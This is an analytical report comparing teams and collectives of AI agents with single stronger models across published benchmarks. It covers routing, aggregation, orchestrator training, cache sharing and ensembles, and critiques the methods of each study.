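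Mixing did slightly better when the questions came from all three subjects and each model was best at one of them. The best mixture scored 60.0 per cent, against 59.7 for six answers from the model with the highest overall average. But a system that was given each question's subject, and took all six answers from the specialist in it, scored higher than either, at 62.7.

A system can learn by itself which model to use for each question. In *The Avengers*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) used ten open models with about 7 billion parameters each. They sorted sample questions by meaning into 64 groups and recorded which model did best in each group. The system sends a new question to the best model for the nearest group, collects ten answers from it and takes a vote. Over 15 sets of questions, the system averaged 70.5, compared with 69.2 for GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's flagship.

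This result is a weaker victory for small models than it seems. In most of the tests, voting over ten answers added almost eight points to the small models' average, far more than the final lead, and Zhang and colleagues do not report using voting with GPT-4.1. They also used 70 per cent of each set of questions to learn which model was best at what, although the system stayed ahead with only 30 per cent. The system's lead on a mathematics contest, 61.7 to 45.0, came entirely from one of its ten models, which scored 61.7 alone. GPT-4.1 led by 88.8 to 73.9 on medical questions, probably because a larger model can store more facts.

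Picking the best small model for each of the 15 sets with hindsight would have averaged 69.6, so the router gained about one point by choosing a model for each question. A perfect router would have averaged 83.7. The 13-point gap between the actual router and a perfect one is another failure of selection, because often one of the ten models had the right answer but the router did not choose it.

### An aggregator that can look things up

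On long research tasks, each attempt consists of dozens of searches and tens of thousands of tokens. Eight such attempts may not fit into one context window, and an aggregator that is given only the final answers can't check which of them are based on good evidence. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave the aggregator tools to check that evidence. It first reads the eight final answers, then searches the full records of the attempts and opens only the passages it selects to check.

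They tested the method on six sets of search and research tasks. A single attempt by GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest of their three models, scored 30.0 on average. Majority voting over eight attempts scored 32.8, using single-attempt scores for the three sets where voting was impossible. An aggregator that saw only the final answers scored 42.6, one that read a summary of each attempt scored 41.2, and one that could search the full records scored 47.9. Searching added about 6 per cent to the cost of the eight attempts, while summarising added 41 per cent.

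Always picking the best of the eight attempts would have scored 56.1, about eight points more than the aggregator did. Lee and colleagues examined the failures in which at least one attempt was right, and saw that the aggregator had most often found the decisive evidence but misread or ignored it. The aggregator rarely worked out a right answer from eight wrong ones.

A more capable aggregator helped a little. When MiniMax-M2.5, a stronger model, combined the eight attempts by GLM-4.7-Flash, the average rose from 47.9 to 48.6. The gain was larger for the simpler methods, at 2.4 points with final answers only and 4.1 with summaries. Using a strong model for the last step and weak ones for the rest is therefore a reasonable design, but the same experiments suggest that using the strong model throughout is better value:

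| Attempts, each set combined by a searching aggregator of the same model | Average score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, one attempt (no aggregator) | 30.0 | $0.03 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, one attempt (no aggregator) | 44.0 | $0.04 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, eight attempts | 47.9 | $0.22 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, two attempts | 50.7 | $0.09 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, four attempts | 55.3 | $0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, eight attempts | 57.3 | $0.32 |

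Eight attempts by the weaker model scored higher than one by the stronger model, but two by the stronger model scored higher still and cost less than half as much as the eight. Most of the weaker model's bill was for web searches and page visits. Without those charges, its eight attempts cost about six cents, the same as the stronger model's two, but still scored almost three points lower.

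## Experiments that compare a team of agents with one agent

Agents in a team can divide the work and tell each other what they find, whereas independent copies of a model can only offer alternative answers to the same question. Coordination takes tokens and time, and several experiments on whether it is worthwhile have produced conflicting results. In the largest, teams scored anywhere from 81 per cent above a single agent to 70 per cent below it, with an average difference close to zero.

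### The same models in five arrangements

That experiment is by Kim and colleagues, who also supplied the definition of a single agent in the first section. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in five arrangements that they call architectures. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The architectures were:

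- A single agent, which does everything in one loop.
- An independent team of three agents that never communicate. A program joins their reports together without comparing them.
- A centralised team, in which an orchestrator directs three workers for up to five rounds and checks their reports.
- A decentralised team of three agents that debate for three rounds and then settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team, with an orchestrator and workers who can also message each other.

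The table shows the average percentage of tasks that three of these architectures got right.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior financial analyst) | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across many web pages) | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| WorkBench (office work with 16 software tools) | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |
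| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (making items in the game Minecraft) | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Decentralised teams scored highest on office work (66.4 per cent) and on web pages (34.7 per cent). No kind of team scored close to the single agent on PlanCraft.

Financial questions divide easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third assesses its operations, and none has to wait for the others. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, put six blocks of diorite on the grid, and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent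 did any necessary work, and messages between agents used up much of the budget.

Much of the gain on financial questions came without coordination. The independent team, whose agents did not communicate, scored 20 percentage points higher than the single agent, and the orchestrator added only eight more. Three agents searching separately look through more material than one, though a single agent might have done the same with more time.

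Kim and colleagues say that they matched the total budget, but the settings they list allow a single agent ten steps, a decentralised team 27 and the workers in a centralised team 45. They also report that centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents but achieved only about a third as many successes per token. The teams therefore probably used more computation, so their losses to single agents are stronger evidence than their gains.

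### How errors spread through a team

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures estimate, from the tokens in each team's records, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Across all the benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and single agents on 53 per cent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

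An orchestrator that checks reports catches some mistakes. Agents in independent teams lost track of an established fact at a rate of 24.1 per cent and contradicted themselves at a rate of 16.8 per cent, compared with 8.3 and 9.1 per cent in centralised teams. More communication did not always help. Misunderstood messages and conflicts over who should do what affected 12.4 per cent of the hybrid teams' work, but only 1.8 per cent of the centralised teams'.

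The amplification figures also did not help predict which configurations scored well, possibly because the study uses one figure per architecture for all tasks. A single figure can't reflect how much more damage an unchecked mistake does in a long chain of steps than in a set of separate searches.

### Whether stronger models still gain from a team

The study appeared in a journal under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which is what the researchers regard as their main result. They estimate that adding agents starts to lower performance once a single agent gets more than about 45 per cent of the tasks right.

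A calculation shows why there might be such a threshold. Suppose a team solves 25 per cent of the tasks that a single agent would fail, but fails 30 per cent of those that the single agent would solve, because of lost information or wasted effort. If the single agent is right 35 per cent of the time, the team gains about 16 points and loses 10.5. If the single agent is right 60 per cent of the time, the team gains 10 points and loses 18. The gains and losses are equal when the single agent is right about 45 per cent of the time. This threshold would be higher for a team that fails fewer of the tasks the single agent would solve, so it need not be the same for every task.

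The six benchmarks fit the threshold only roughly. Teams did better than the single agent on financial questions, where the single agent scored below 45 per cent, and worse on software bugs and PlanCraft, where it scored above 45 per cent. But decentralised teams did slightly better on office work, where the single agent already scored 62.9, and centralised teams did worse on Terminal-Bench, where it scored only 34.4.

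The statistical support is also weaker than the title suggests. The fitted model's term for shrinking returns is no longer significant (*p* = 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the correlation between results on the same benchmark. The term that remains significant shows only that scores are higher on tasks where the single agent does well, not whether adding agents helps. Chance can also make returns appear to shrink, since a lucky score for the single agent makes the team look worse by comparison. On two of the benchmarks, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so luck could easily move a score by 20 points.

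The full statistical model explains about 37 per cent of the variance in scores for configurations it was not fitted to. A simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36 per cent, so the measurements of messages, overhead and errors add very little. Kim and colleagues report that the full model still correctly predicts the best architecture for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. But when they tested it on three newer AI models, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three, and it was wrong each time.

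The results for those three models give some support to the idea of shrinking returns. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48. The best teams all scored about the same, so the model that was best alone gained least. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results exaggerates all three gains.

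A stronger model can also be given harder problems, on which it again fails often enough to need help. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model far more capable than any that Kim and colleagues used, on 23 of the hardest problems from a mathematics benchmark. Independent agents solved 35 per cent, a team of four solved 57 per cent, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78 per cent, or 18 of the 23. Agents left to themselves tended to stick to one line of reasoning, so the phased organisation explored alternatives and had a team check each promising answer. With so few problems the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gain from eight solutions to 18 is too large to be explained by luck. Strong models can evidently still benefit from being organised, at least on problems that they usually fail to solve alone.

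### Finishing sooner

A team may also be useful because it finishes sooner, even if its work is no better. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured teams' speed on three programming jobs: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data, and a drawing made with code. Their study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in the journal PNAS in November. Each job had 20 subtasks, of which 18 were independent in the most parallel version, 10 in the mixed version, and 4 in the most sequential version. Each team consisted of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

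Amdahl's law limits five agents to finishing these versions 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one agent, from the most parallel version to the most sequential. The researchers first assigned the subtasks themselves, so the agents only had to carry them out. Teams typically worked 2.2 times as fast as one agent on the most parallel version and gained almost nothing on the most sequential one. Claude's teams came close to the limit on the parallel jobs, while the other two models' teams fell clearly short of it.

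When the agents had to divide the work among themselves, the typical team was slower than one agent. Over all versions and team sizes, the median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times when the work was assigned. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished code, and started on functions before the parts they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests during the work rose from 4 to 19. The agents also exchanged many more messages and often spent a whole round of discussion without completing anything.

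Fixed assignments also have a drawback, because no other agent can take over from a slow one. In a typical round, the slowest agent finished 2.6 seconds after the average one when the work was assigned, and 1.4 seconds after it when agents could pick up whatever was left. But this drawback was small compared with the benefit of avoiding the conflicts.

On the most sequential jobs, teams with assigned work used an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

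The advantage of central planning in these tests is probably an upper limit, because the plan came from people who knew exactly which subtasks depended on which. An AI orchestrator would have to work that out and could get it wrong. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found little overall difference between centralised teams (46.3 per cent) and decentralised teams (47.7 per cent). Another possible reason is that their decentralised teams mostly debated answers, and agents that are debating can't accidentally delete each other's work.

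### Equal budgets for thinking

Tran and Kiela fixed the budget more strictly by limiting the total number of reasoning tokens, whether one agent used them all or several agents shared them. The questions required several facts in sequence, for example which castle stands in the city where the band behind a certain album was formed. Tran and Kiela tested five kinds of team and four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams.

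| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Two debaters | Planner with workers in sequence | Independent workers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent outperformed every team. With 10,000, it was barely ahead of the best team, because it had stopped improving well before that point. The independent workers gained most from a larger budget, since 1,000 tokens left each worker too few to reason properly.

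Teams did better than single agents at a limit of 100 tokens, but this is weak evidence about teamwork because 100 tokens are too few for either to reason usefully. The limit also excludes prompts and final answers, so a team, which makes several calls, can do some of its reasoning in the messages between calls. This may give teams an advantage when the limit is very low.

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly alone and 337 as a team of a planner and workers. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things per question. It also used about twice as many tokens, because the single agent stopped well short of its limit. The broader search helped the team answer 72 questions that the single agent had got wrong, but the team also strayed from the question and missed 124 that the single agent had got right. In 23 of those 124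 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

The team correctly answered 9 per cent of the questions that the single agent got wrong, but failed on 32 per cent of those it got right. At those rates, a team would match a single agent that is right 22 per cent of the time, far below the break-even point of 45 per cent that Kim and colleagues estimated. An ideal selector that always chose the better of the two answers would have been right on 461 questions. That is more than either system got right alone, though running both would also have used more tokens.

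Debate beat the ordinary single agent on the harder set of questions, by 47.0 to 41.9 per cent, when both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with 5,000 tokens. The single agent made up most of the difference, reaching 45.5 per cent, when it was told to list the possible interpretations of the question before answering. Some of the benefit of debate evidently comes just from making the model think for longer.

### A team of small models against one larger model

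In the experiments described so far, the team and the single agent used the same model. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of 8-billion-parameter models with a single 32-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family. The team had an orchestrator and three workers: one searched the web, one wrote and ran code, and one read files. The larger model could use these tools itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the single agents and the orchestrator reasoned step by step before acting.

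| Benchmark | 8B model alone, with tools | Team of 8B models | 32B model alone, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (everyday research with tools) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| MuSiQue (chains of facts) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

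The team equalled the larger model on GAIA, beat it on AIME and scored slightly lower on the other three benchmarks. When the workers reasoned step by step too, the team scored 24.8 on GAIA, answering three more of the 165 questions correctly than the larger model. The team won by a wide margin on GAIA only when the larger model had no tools, which reduced that model's score to 11.5.

With its reasoning turned on, the orchestrator solved the AIME problems without calling any of its workers, so the result is only weak evidence for teamwork. Its advantage seems to have come from the system's structured memory, which held a written plan followed by a short record of each step. Without this memory its score fell to 36.7, the same as the 8-billion-parameter model scored with no tools or team. The larger model didn't have this memory in the comparison, so the test doesn't show which model would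 do better if both had it.

On GAIA and MuSiQue, which require tools, the team was only about one point better than the same small model working alone, a difference of two questions on each benchmark. The large gains were on science and mathematics, where the orchestrator hardly used its workers. The experiment therefore shows that a small model with tools can come close to a larger one on tool-heavy tasks, but not that it needs other agents to do so.

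Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's ability matters more than the workers'. On GAIA, replacing the 8B workers with 1.7B or 32B ones changed the score by less than a point, while letting the orchestrator reason before acting raised the score from 12.7 to 23.0. A larger orchestrator did not clearly help. When every component reasoned, a 32B orchestrator with 8B workers scored 21.2, while the team with an 8B orchestrator scored 24.8.

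Kim and colleagues found the reverse in their tests of mixed teams. Each centralised team combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, and teams did better when the workers used the strong model than when the orchestrator did. The scores were 42 against 37 per cent for Anthropic's models, 23 against 18 for Google's and 21 against 19 for OpenAI's. These differences are small, and the two findings are compatible because the workers had different jobs. In Żywot and colleagues' system, a worker ran one search or one program and returned the result, which a tiny model can do. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a worker had to investigate part of a question over several steps, and an orchestrator cannot recover a fact that its workers missed.

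### Groups of up to 128 agents

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They estimate that doubling a team from three agents to six nearly triples the total number of turns, so with a fixed budget each agent soon has very little left for its own reasoning.

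*Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026), a study from NTT Research and Harvard, tested up to 128 agents on a much simpler task. The agents have to identify a country's flag, but each sees only a rectangle covering a sixteenth of it. They talk in random pairs, and each remembers the last eight messages it heard. A red and white corner could belong to several countries' flags, so most agents have to rely partly on what others tell them.

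With copies of GPT-4o, average accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and lower in groups of 32, 64 and 128. Groups of four agreed on a wrong country in about 30 per cent of games, while groups of 128 never did. But in almost 60 per cent of games, the groups of 128 ended split between two or more countries, usually the right one and a plausible alternative.

Suppose that one rectangle in five proves which country is right, and one in 20 seems to prove a particular wrong one. Agents with either kind of evidence rarely change their answers. In a group of four, there is a 41 per cent chance that no agent has the real proof, and the group may then settle on any answer. In a group of 16, that chance is only 3 per cent, and there is still a 44 per cent chance that no agent has the misleading evidence. A group of 64 almost certainly includes at least one agent with each kind. The two sides then keep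 repeating their case to the undecided agents, and neither can persuade the other.

Accuracy fell modestly as groups grew. Groups of 16 agents agreed on the right country in about half of games and groups of 128 in about 40 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance with 40 games at each size. The shift from agreement on the wrong country to lasting disagreement was far larger. A split group still contains the right answer, so a good procedure for weighing the evidence could recover it, whereas a group that has agreed on the wrong country shows no sign of the error.

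A team can weigh its evidence by adding a manager model that reads every report but sees no part of the flag. With eight observers, a GPT-5.4 manager was right in 57 per cent of games and a GPT-4o manager in about 48 per cent, so the quality of the model that combined the reports clearly mattered here.

In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, an article for NTT Research's business readers, Shaw advises companies to find the point at which more agents stop helping. Shaw adds that the figure of 16 applies only to this task, model and way of communicating. The game also has no single agent to compare with the group. A model that could see the whole flag would need no discussion, so the game shows how a group handles evidence split among its members, but not whether splitting the evidence was a good idea.

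### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments held different things equal. Tran and Kiela fixed the number of thinking tokens, which doesn't count the time a team saves by working in parallel. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured elapsed time and let the number of tokens grow. A team that finishes a job twice as fast with four times the tokens does well by their measure but poorly when compute is held equal. Żywot and colleagues did not hold computation equal, but their team of small models probably used less than the larger model, since on the same two chips it took an average of 8.5 seconds per question, compared with 34.3 for the larger model. A tie in accuracy is then a good result for the team, although it is due mostly to short notes and a small, fast model.

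None of these comparisons applies the strictest standard, which is whether a team can solve problems that no member could solve alone, however many times it tried. Testing this would require giving a single agent hundreds of attempts at each problem, then giving the team the problems that agent never solved.

The experiments' tasks differ as much as their budgets. A question about a company's finances can be split into several searches that run at once. A question that depends on a chain of four facts has to be worked through in order, and agents can lose part of the question at each handover. This difference is enough to explain why the same sort of planner and workers could do well on one kind of research and badly on another. Programming falls in between, and a team can do well or badly at it depending on who divides the work.

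The single agent's performance also matters, mainly because it affects the balance between the failures a team fixes and the successes it spoils. Better models leave fewer failures to fix, but they may also write clearer messages and follow a plan more closely, which would help the team spoil fewer successes. Nobody has measured the rates of fixing and spoiling for the same team design across several generations of models, so it is not yet clear whether the break-even point rises as models improve.

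Almost all of these teams had fewer than ten members, and none had been trained to work together. Researchers took models made to answer a single user and told them in a prompt that they were working with other agents. Such instructions can matter more than the number of agents or their arrangement. In one version of the flag game, every agent could see all the others' current guesses. Pavlova and Tanaka raised the accuracy of groups of eight from 54 to 81 per cent by changing the one line of the prompt that told agents how much weight to give those guesses.

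## Experiments with closer integration: trained orchestrators and exchange of internal states

Changing one line in a prompt helped the flag-guessing agents more than adding agents did, so training models to work together might help even more. Developers have trained some models to direct others, and have built links that let models exchange internal states instead of text. With enough integration of this kind, a collective becomes a single network.

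### Teaching an orchestrator to delegate

Most teams of agents follow roles that a programmer wrote for them. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that this would soon change. At the time, the prompt for Anthropic's research tool fixed how many agents the lead agent should start. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase that people added to their questions until developers trained models to reason without it. Training could likewise teach a model when to create helpers, how to divide a job among them, and not to start 50 agents on a simple task.

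Epoch AI acknowledged that teams offer large gains only on tasks whose parts need little shared context. It expected most economically valuable tasks to meet that condition, though it called the true share an open problem.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model trained in this way five months later. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, and training adjusts its parameters to make the more successful attempts likelier. An attempt by Kimi's team goes as follows:

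1. The orchestrator receives a task that is too long for one agent to finish within its limits, such as a question about a hundred documents. Nothing in the prompt tells it to delegate.
2. It either uses a tool itself or creates a group of workers and writes instructions for each. The workers run at the same time.
3. The workers return their results, without the full record of how they got them. The orchestrator then starts another stage or answers.
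4. Training scores the whole attempt and adjusts the orchestrator. The workers, which are earlier versions of the same model, never change.

Moonshot kept the workers fixed because it is hard to assign credit within a team. The final answer can be right despite one worker's mistake or wrong despite many good reports, so training all the models at once would reward some bad work and discourage some good work.

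The score for an attempt is

*r*(result) + λ₁ *r*(parallel) + λ₂ *r*(finished).

The first term depends on the quality of the answer. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating workers, because without this reward it tends to do everything itself. But an orchestrator could collect that reward by starting many workers with nothing useful to do, so the third term rewards subtasks that the workers complete. Both λs shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the answer's quality.

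Moonshot also limited the length of each attempt, counting only the slowest worker at each stage toward the limit. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start ten workers, of which nine need 6 steps and one needs 20. The stage counts as 21 steps, although the team takes 75 in total. Splitting the long job evenly between two workers reduces the count to 11 but leaves the total at 75, so the orchestrator learns to save time but not computation.

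On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent as a single agent and 78.4 as a swarm. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many separate facts, the swarm scored 79.0 to the single agent's 72.7 and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. The second-largest gain, from 41.6 to 58.3, was on Moonshot's own set of tasks designed to reward parallel work.

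A single agent achieved 80 per cent of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp, scoring 74.9, by discarding its accumulated history whenever its context window filled up. The swarm gets a similar benefit because each worker starts with an empty window and the workers' accumulated history stays out of the orchestrator's window.

It is also unclear how much the training contributed. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training, so the orchestrator probably learned something useful. But the final comparisons test the swarm against a single agent, not against an untrained orchestrator directing the same workers, and they don't hold computation equal.

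### How the next single model compares with the last swarm

Moonshot AI has released models quickly enough to allow a rough version of this report's main comparison, between many copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. *Kimi K2.6* raised the maximum number of workers from 100 to 300 in April 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for K2.5, and a context window of a million tokens, about four times the previous size. The table gives the models' BrowseComp scores in per cent.

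| Model | One agent, full history kept | One agent that clears or condenses its history | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | not given | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 90.4 | 91.2 | not given |

Both times, a single agent running the new model beat a swarm of the old one within about three months. K3 did so without any management of its history, probably because of both its larger window and its greater ability. A swarm was worth less than one generation of progress on this test, and tripling the maximum number of workers did not increase its lead over a single agent, which was 3.5 points for K2.5 and 3.1 for K2.6. (Scores near 100 leave less room for improvement, and Moonshot does not give the number of workers that the swarms actually used.)

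The swarm still exists because finishing sooner is valuable in itself. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* describes a version that runs on K3, still with the same training method and a limit of 300 workers. In one example, 300 workers found the top three video creators in each of 100 subjects, a job in which no worker needs to know what another has found. According to the page, the swarm is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, but swarm tasks use considerably more of a customer's allowance.

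### A small model that directs larger ones

A trained orchestrator can be less capable than its workers. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model to direct much larger ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, as well as some weaker open models.

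The Conductor reads a problem and writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step has an instruction, the name of the model that should carry it out, and a list of the earlier results that model may see. For one programming problem, it asked one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it. In training, the Conductor received no points for a plan that software could not read, half a point for a readable plan that led to a wrong answer, and a full point for a right answer. It needed only 960 practice problems. Over time, it began to write more specific instructions and add steps for checking the work.

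Across seven tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the Conductor's teams averaged 77.3 per cent, compared with 74.8 for GPT-5, the best single worker. Choosing the best worker for each test with hindsight would have given 75.8. So about one point of the gain could have come from sending each kind of problem to the right model, while the remaining 1.5 points required the models to work together or receive better instructions.

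The gain was much larger in tests with tighter limits on the models' reasoning. On three sets of problems unlike those in training, the teams averaged 61.9 per cent and the best worker 52.3. But a plan with several steps lets the models reason several times, which helps more when each round of reasoning is short.

Since GPT-5 was on the team, these results show that a small model can help strong ones, but not that weak models can replace a strong one. Nielsen and colleagues came closer to testing replacement when they retrained the Conductor on changing groups of workers and then let it use only the open models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Those teams beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10 per cent. However, the comparison again used the tighter limits, under which Claude scored 35 per cent on a mathematics contest where it could otherwise score 74.

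A version of the Conductor with 3 billion parameters learned to pick the same workers as the larger version, but scored lower on programming because it wrote worse instructions. Choosing a worker evidently takes less ability than writing instructions for it. *Trinity* (2025), another Sakana AI project, uses a coordinator with about 0.6 billion parameters. At each turn, the coordinator chooses which model should act and whether that model should think, work or verify, but it does not write instructions. The system scored 86.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

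The Conductor used three steps on average out of a possible five, although nothing in its training penalised long plans. It typically used two for multiple-choice questions and three or four for hard programming problems. A retrained version could call itself to revise a plan. It made less than twice as many calls, and the average score on the three unfamiliar sets rose by only about a point, from 61.9 to 63.0.

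### Passing internal states instead of text

An orchestrator still communicates in text, however good its messages are. Models can instead pass each other the numbers they compute while processing text. For every token, each layer of a language model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which the model uses when it generates text. Together, these form the model's key-value cache, which contains much of the information it has computed about the text so far.

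*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) lets one model use another's cache. Both models read the same question, and a separate network, the fuser, combines their caches. A switch for each layer controls whether the result is added to the receiving model's cache. The receiving model then writes the answer. Training changes the fuser but not the two models.

In the main example, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B and the sender was Qwen2.5-0.5B, both tiny by current standards. Sending a written analysis took 1.6 seconds per question on one test, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens one after another. Fusing the caches took 0.09 seconds, and the whole process took 0.45 seconds. Average accuracy across four sets of multiple-choice questions also improved.

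| Arrangement | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver alone, after extra training | 41.5 |
| Receiver with a written analysis from the other model | 42.6 |
| Receiver linked to a second copy of itself | 46.4 |
| Receiver linked to the other model | 48.0 |

The cache beat the written analysis by more than five points, but the comparison favours the cache because the fuser had been trained and the models that exchanged text had not. Extra training alone improved the receiver by 4.5 points. Linking it to a second copy of itself added another five, although the copy contains no knowledge that the receiver lacks. Replacing the copy with a different model added the last 1.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from extra training and extra processing, and little from combining two models' knowledge.

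Caches can nevertheless carry knowledge that a model is bad at putting into words. Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model not trained to follow instructions, scored between 1 and 6 per cent on the four sets, mostly because it failed to answer in the required way. When the small receiver used the larger model's cache, accuracy rose to 48.8 per cent. A written analysis from the same model raised accuracy less, to 45.8 per cent, and took about ten times as long or more.

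The main obstacle is compatibility, because different models may split text into different tokens or have different numbers of layers. Replacing the receiver's cache with a translated version of the other model's cache reduced average accuracy to 20.7 per cent, far below what the receiver scored alone. The fuser works only because it adds to the receiver's cache. With 478 million parameters, it is nearly as large as the models it connects.

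Each fuser also works for only one pair of models in one direction, so fifty different models that all sent caches to each other would need 2,450 fusers. Fu and colleagues call linking larger numbers of models an open problem. They found that a much weaker model can mislead a stronger one through its cache, just as it can through text. The improvement was smaller for larger receivers, which had less to gain from the other model.

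Copies of one model can exchange internal states without translating them. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, which calculated the theoretical capacity of such exchanges, also tested them. Each agent reasons by feeding its last internal vector back into itself instead of choosing a word, then passes its cache to the next agent. The method required no training. The agents were up to 14.6 per cent more accurate than the single models and text-based teams tested, produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens, and finished about four times as fast. These exchanges are still harder for people to read than text, and large models need fast links to make them.

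### Averaging several networks, and turning them back into one

All of these experiments used components that had already been trained. A developer with a fixed amount of training data can instead choose whether to use it to train one large network or several smaller ones. Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford studied this choice in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They assumed that computation would become plentiful while new training text stayed scarce, and ran their main experiments with only 200 million tokens.

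A single network trained for too long on a small amount of text memorises it. Much stronger regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting accidental patterns in its data, fixed this, and larger networks then did steadily better. Extrapolating from these results gave an estimate of the error an infinitely large network would have when predicting new text. Ensembles approached a lower error than this estimate. In an ensemble, several networks train separately from different random starting points, and their predictions for each token are averaged.

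On this measure, several smaller networks can therefore beat a single network of any size trained by the same recipe. Combining ensembles with larger networks and the other improvements made training 5.17 times as data-efficient as the ordinary recipe. An ensemble's members learn separately, but they combine their predictions at every token, so they are more closely integrated than models that vote on finished answers.

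This is probably the most favourable result for collectives in a comparison with a larger model, but the conditions were unusual. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, far more than these networks received, and more data makes a network less likely to learn accidental patterns. The networks were also small, and predicting text slightly better is a much smaller achievement than solving a problem that no member could solve.

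The number of useful members is also modest. If the formula for shared errors in averages applies roughly here, the part of the error that averaging can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of networks. Averaging two networks would remove half of it, averaging eight would remove seven eighths, and adding a thousand more could remove at most the remaining eighth.

An ensemble of eight takes eight times as much computation to run as one member. Konwoo Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate the predictions of others. A student an eighth of the ensemble's size kept 83 per cent of the improvement. Christiano's plan for capability amplification also relies on distillation. A single model learns to imitate the slow collective's answers, and copies of that model form the next collective.

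Distillation weakens the contrast between a collective and a stronger model, because the collective's outputs can be used to train the stronger model. It also limits how long a collective stays ahead, since once a team of models can reliably solve some kind of problem, its developer can train the next model on the solutions. However, the new model can learn only from what the collective managed to produce, and averaged predictions are easier to imitate than months of research by a large team.

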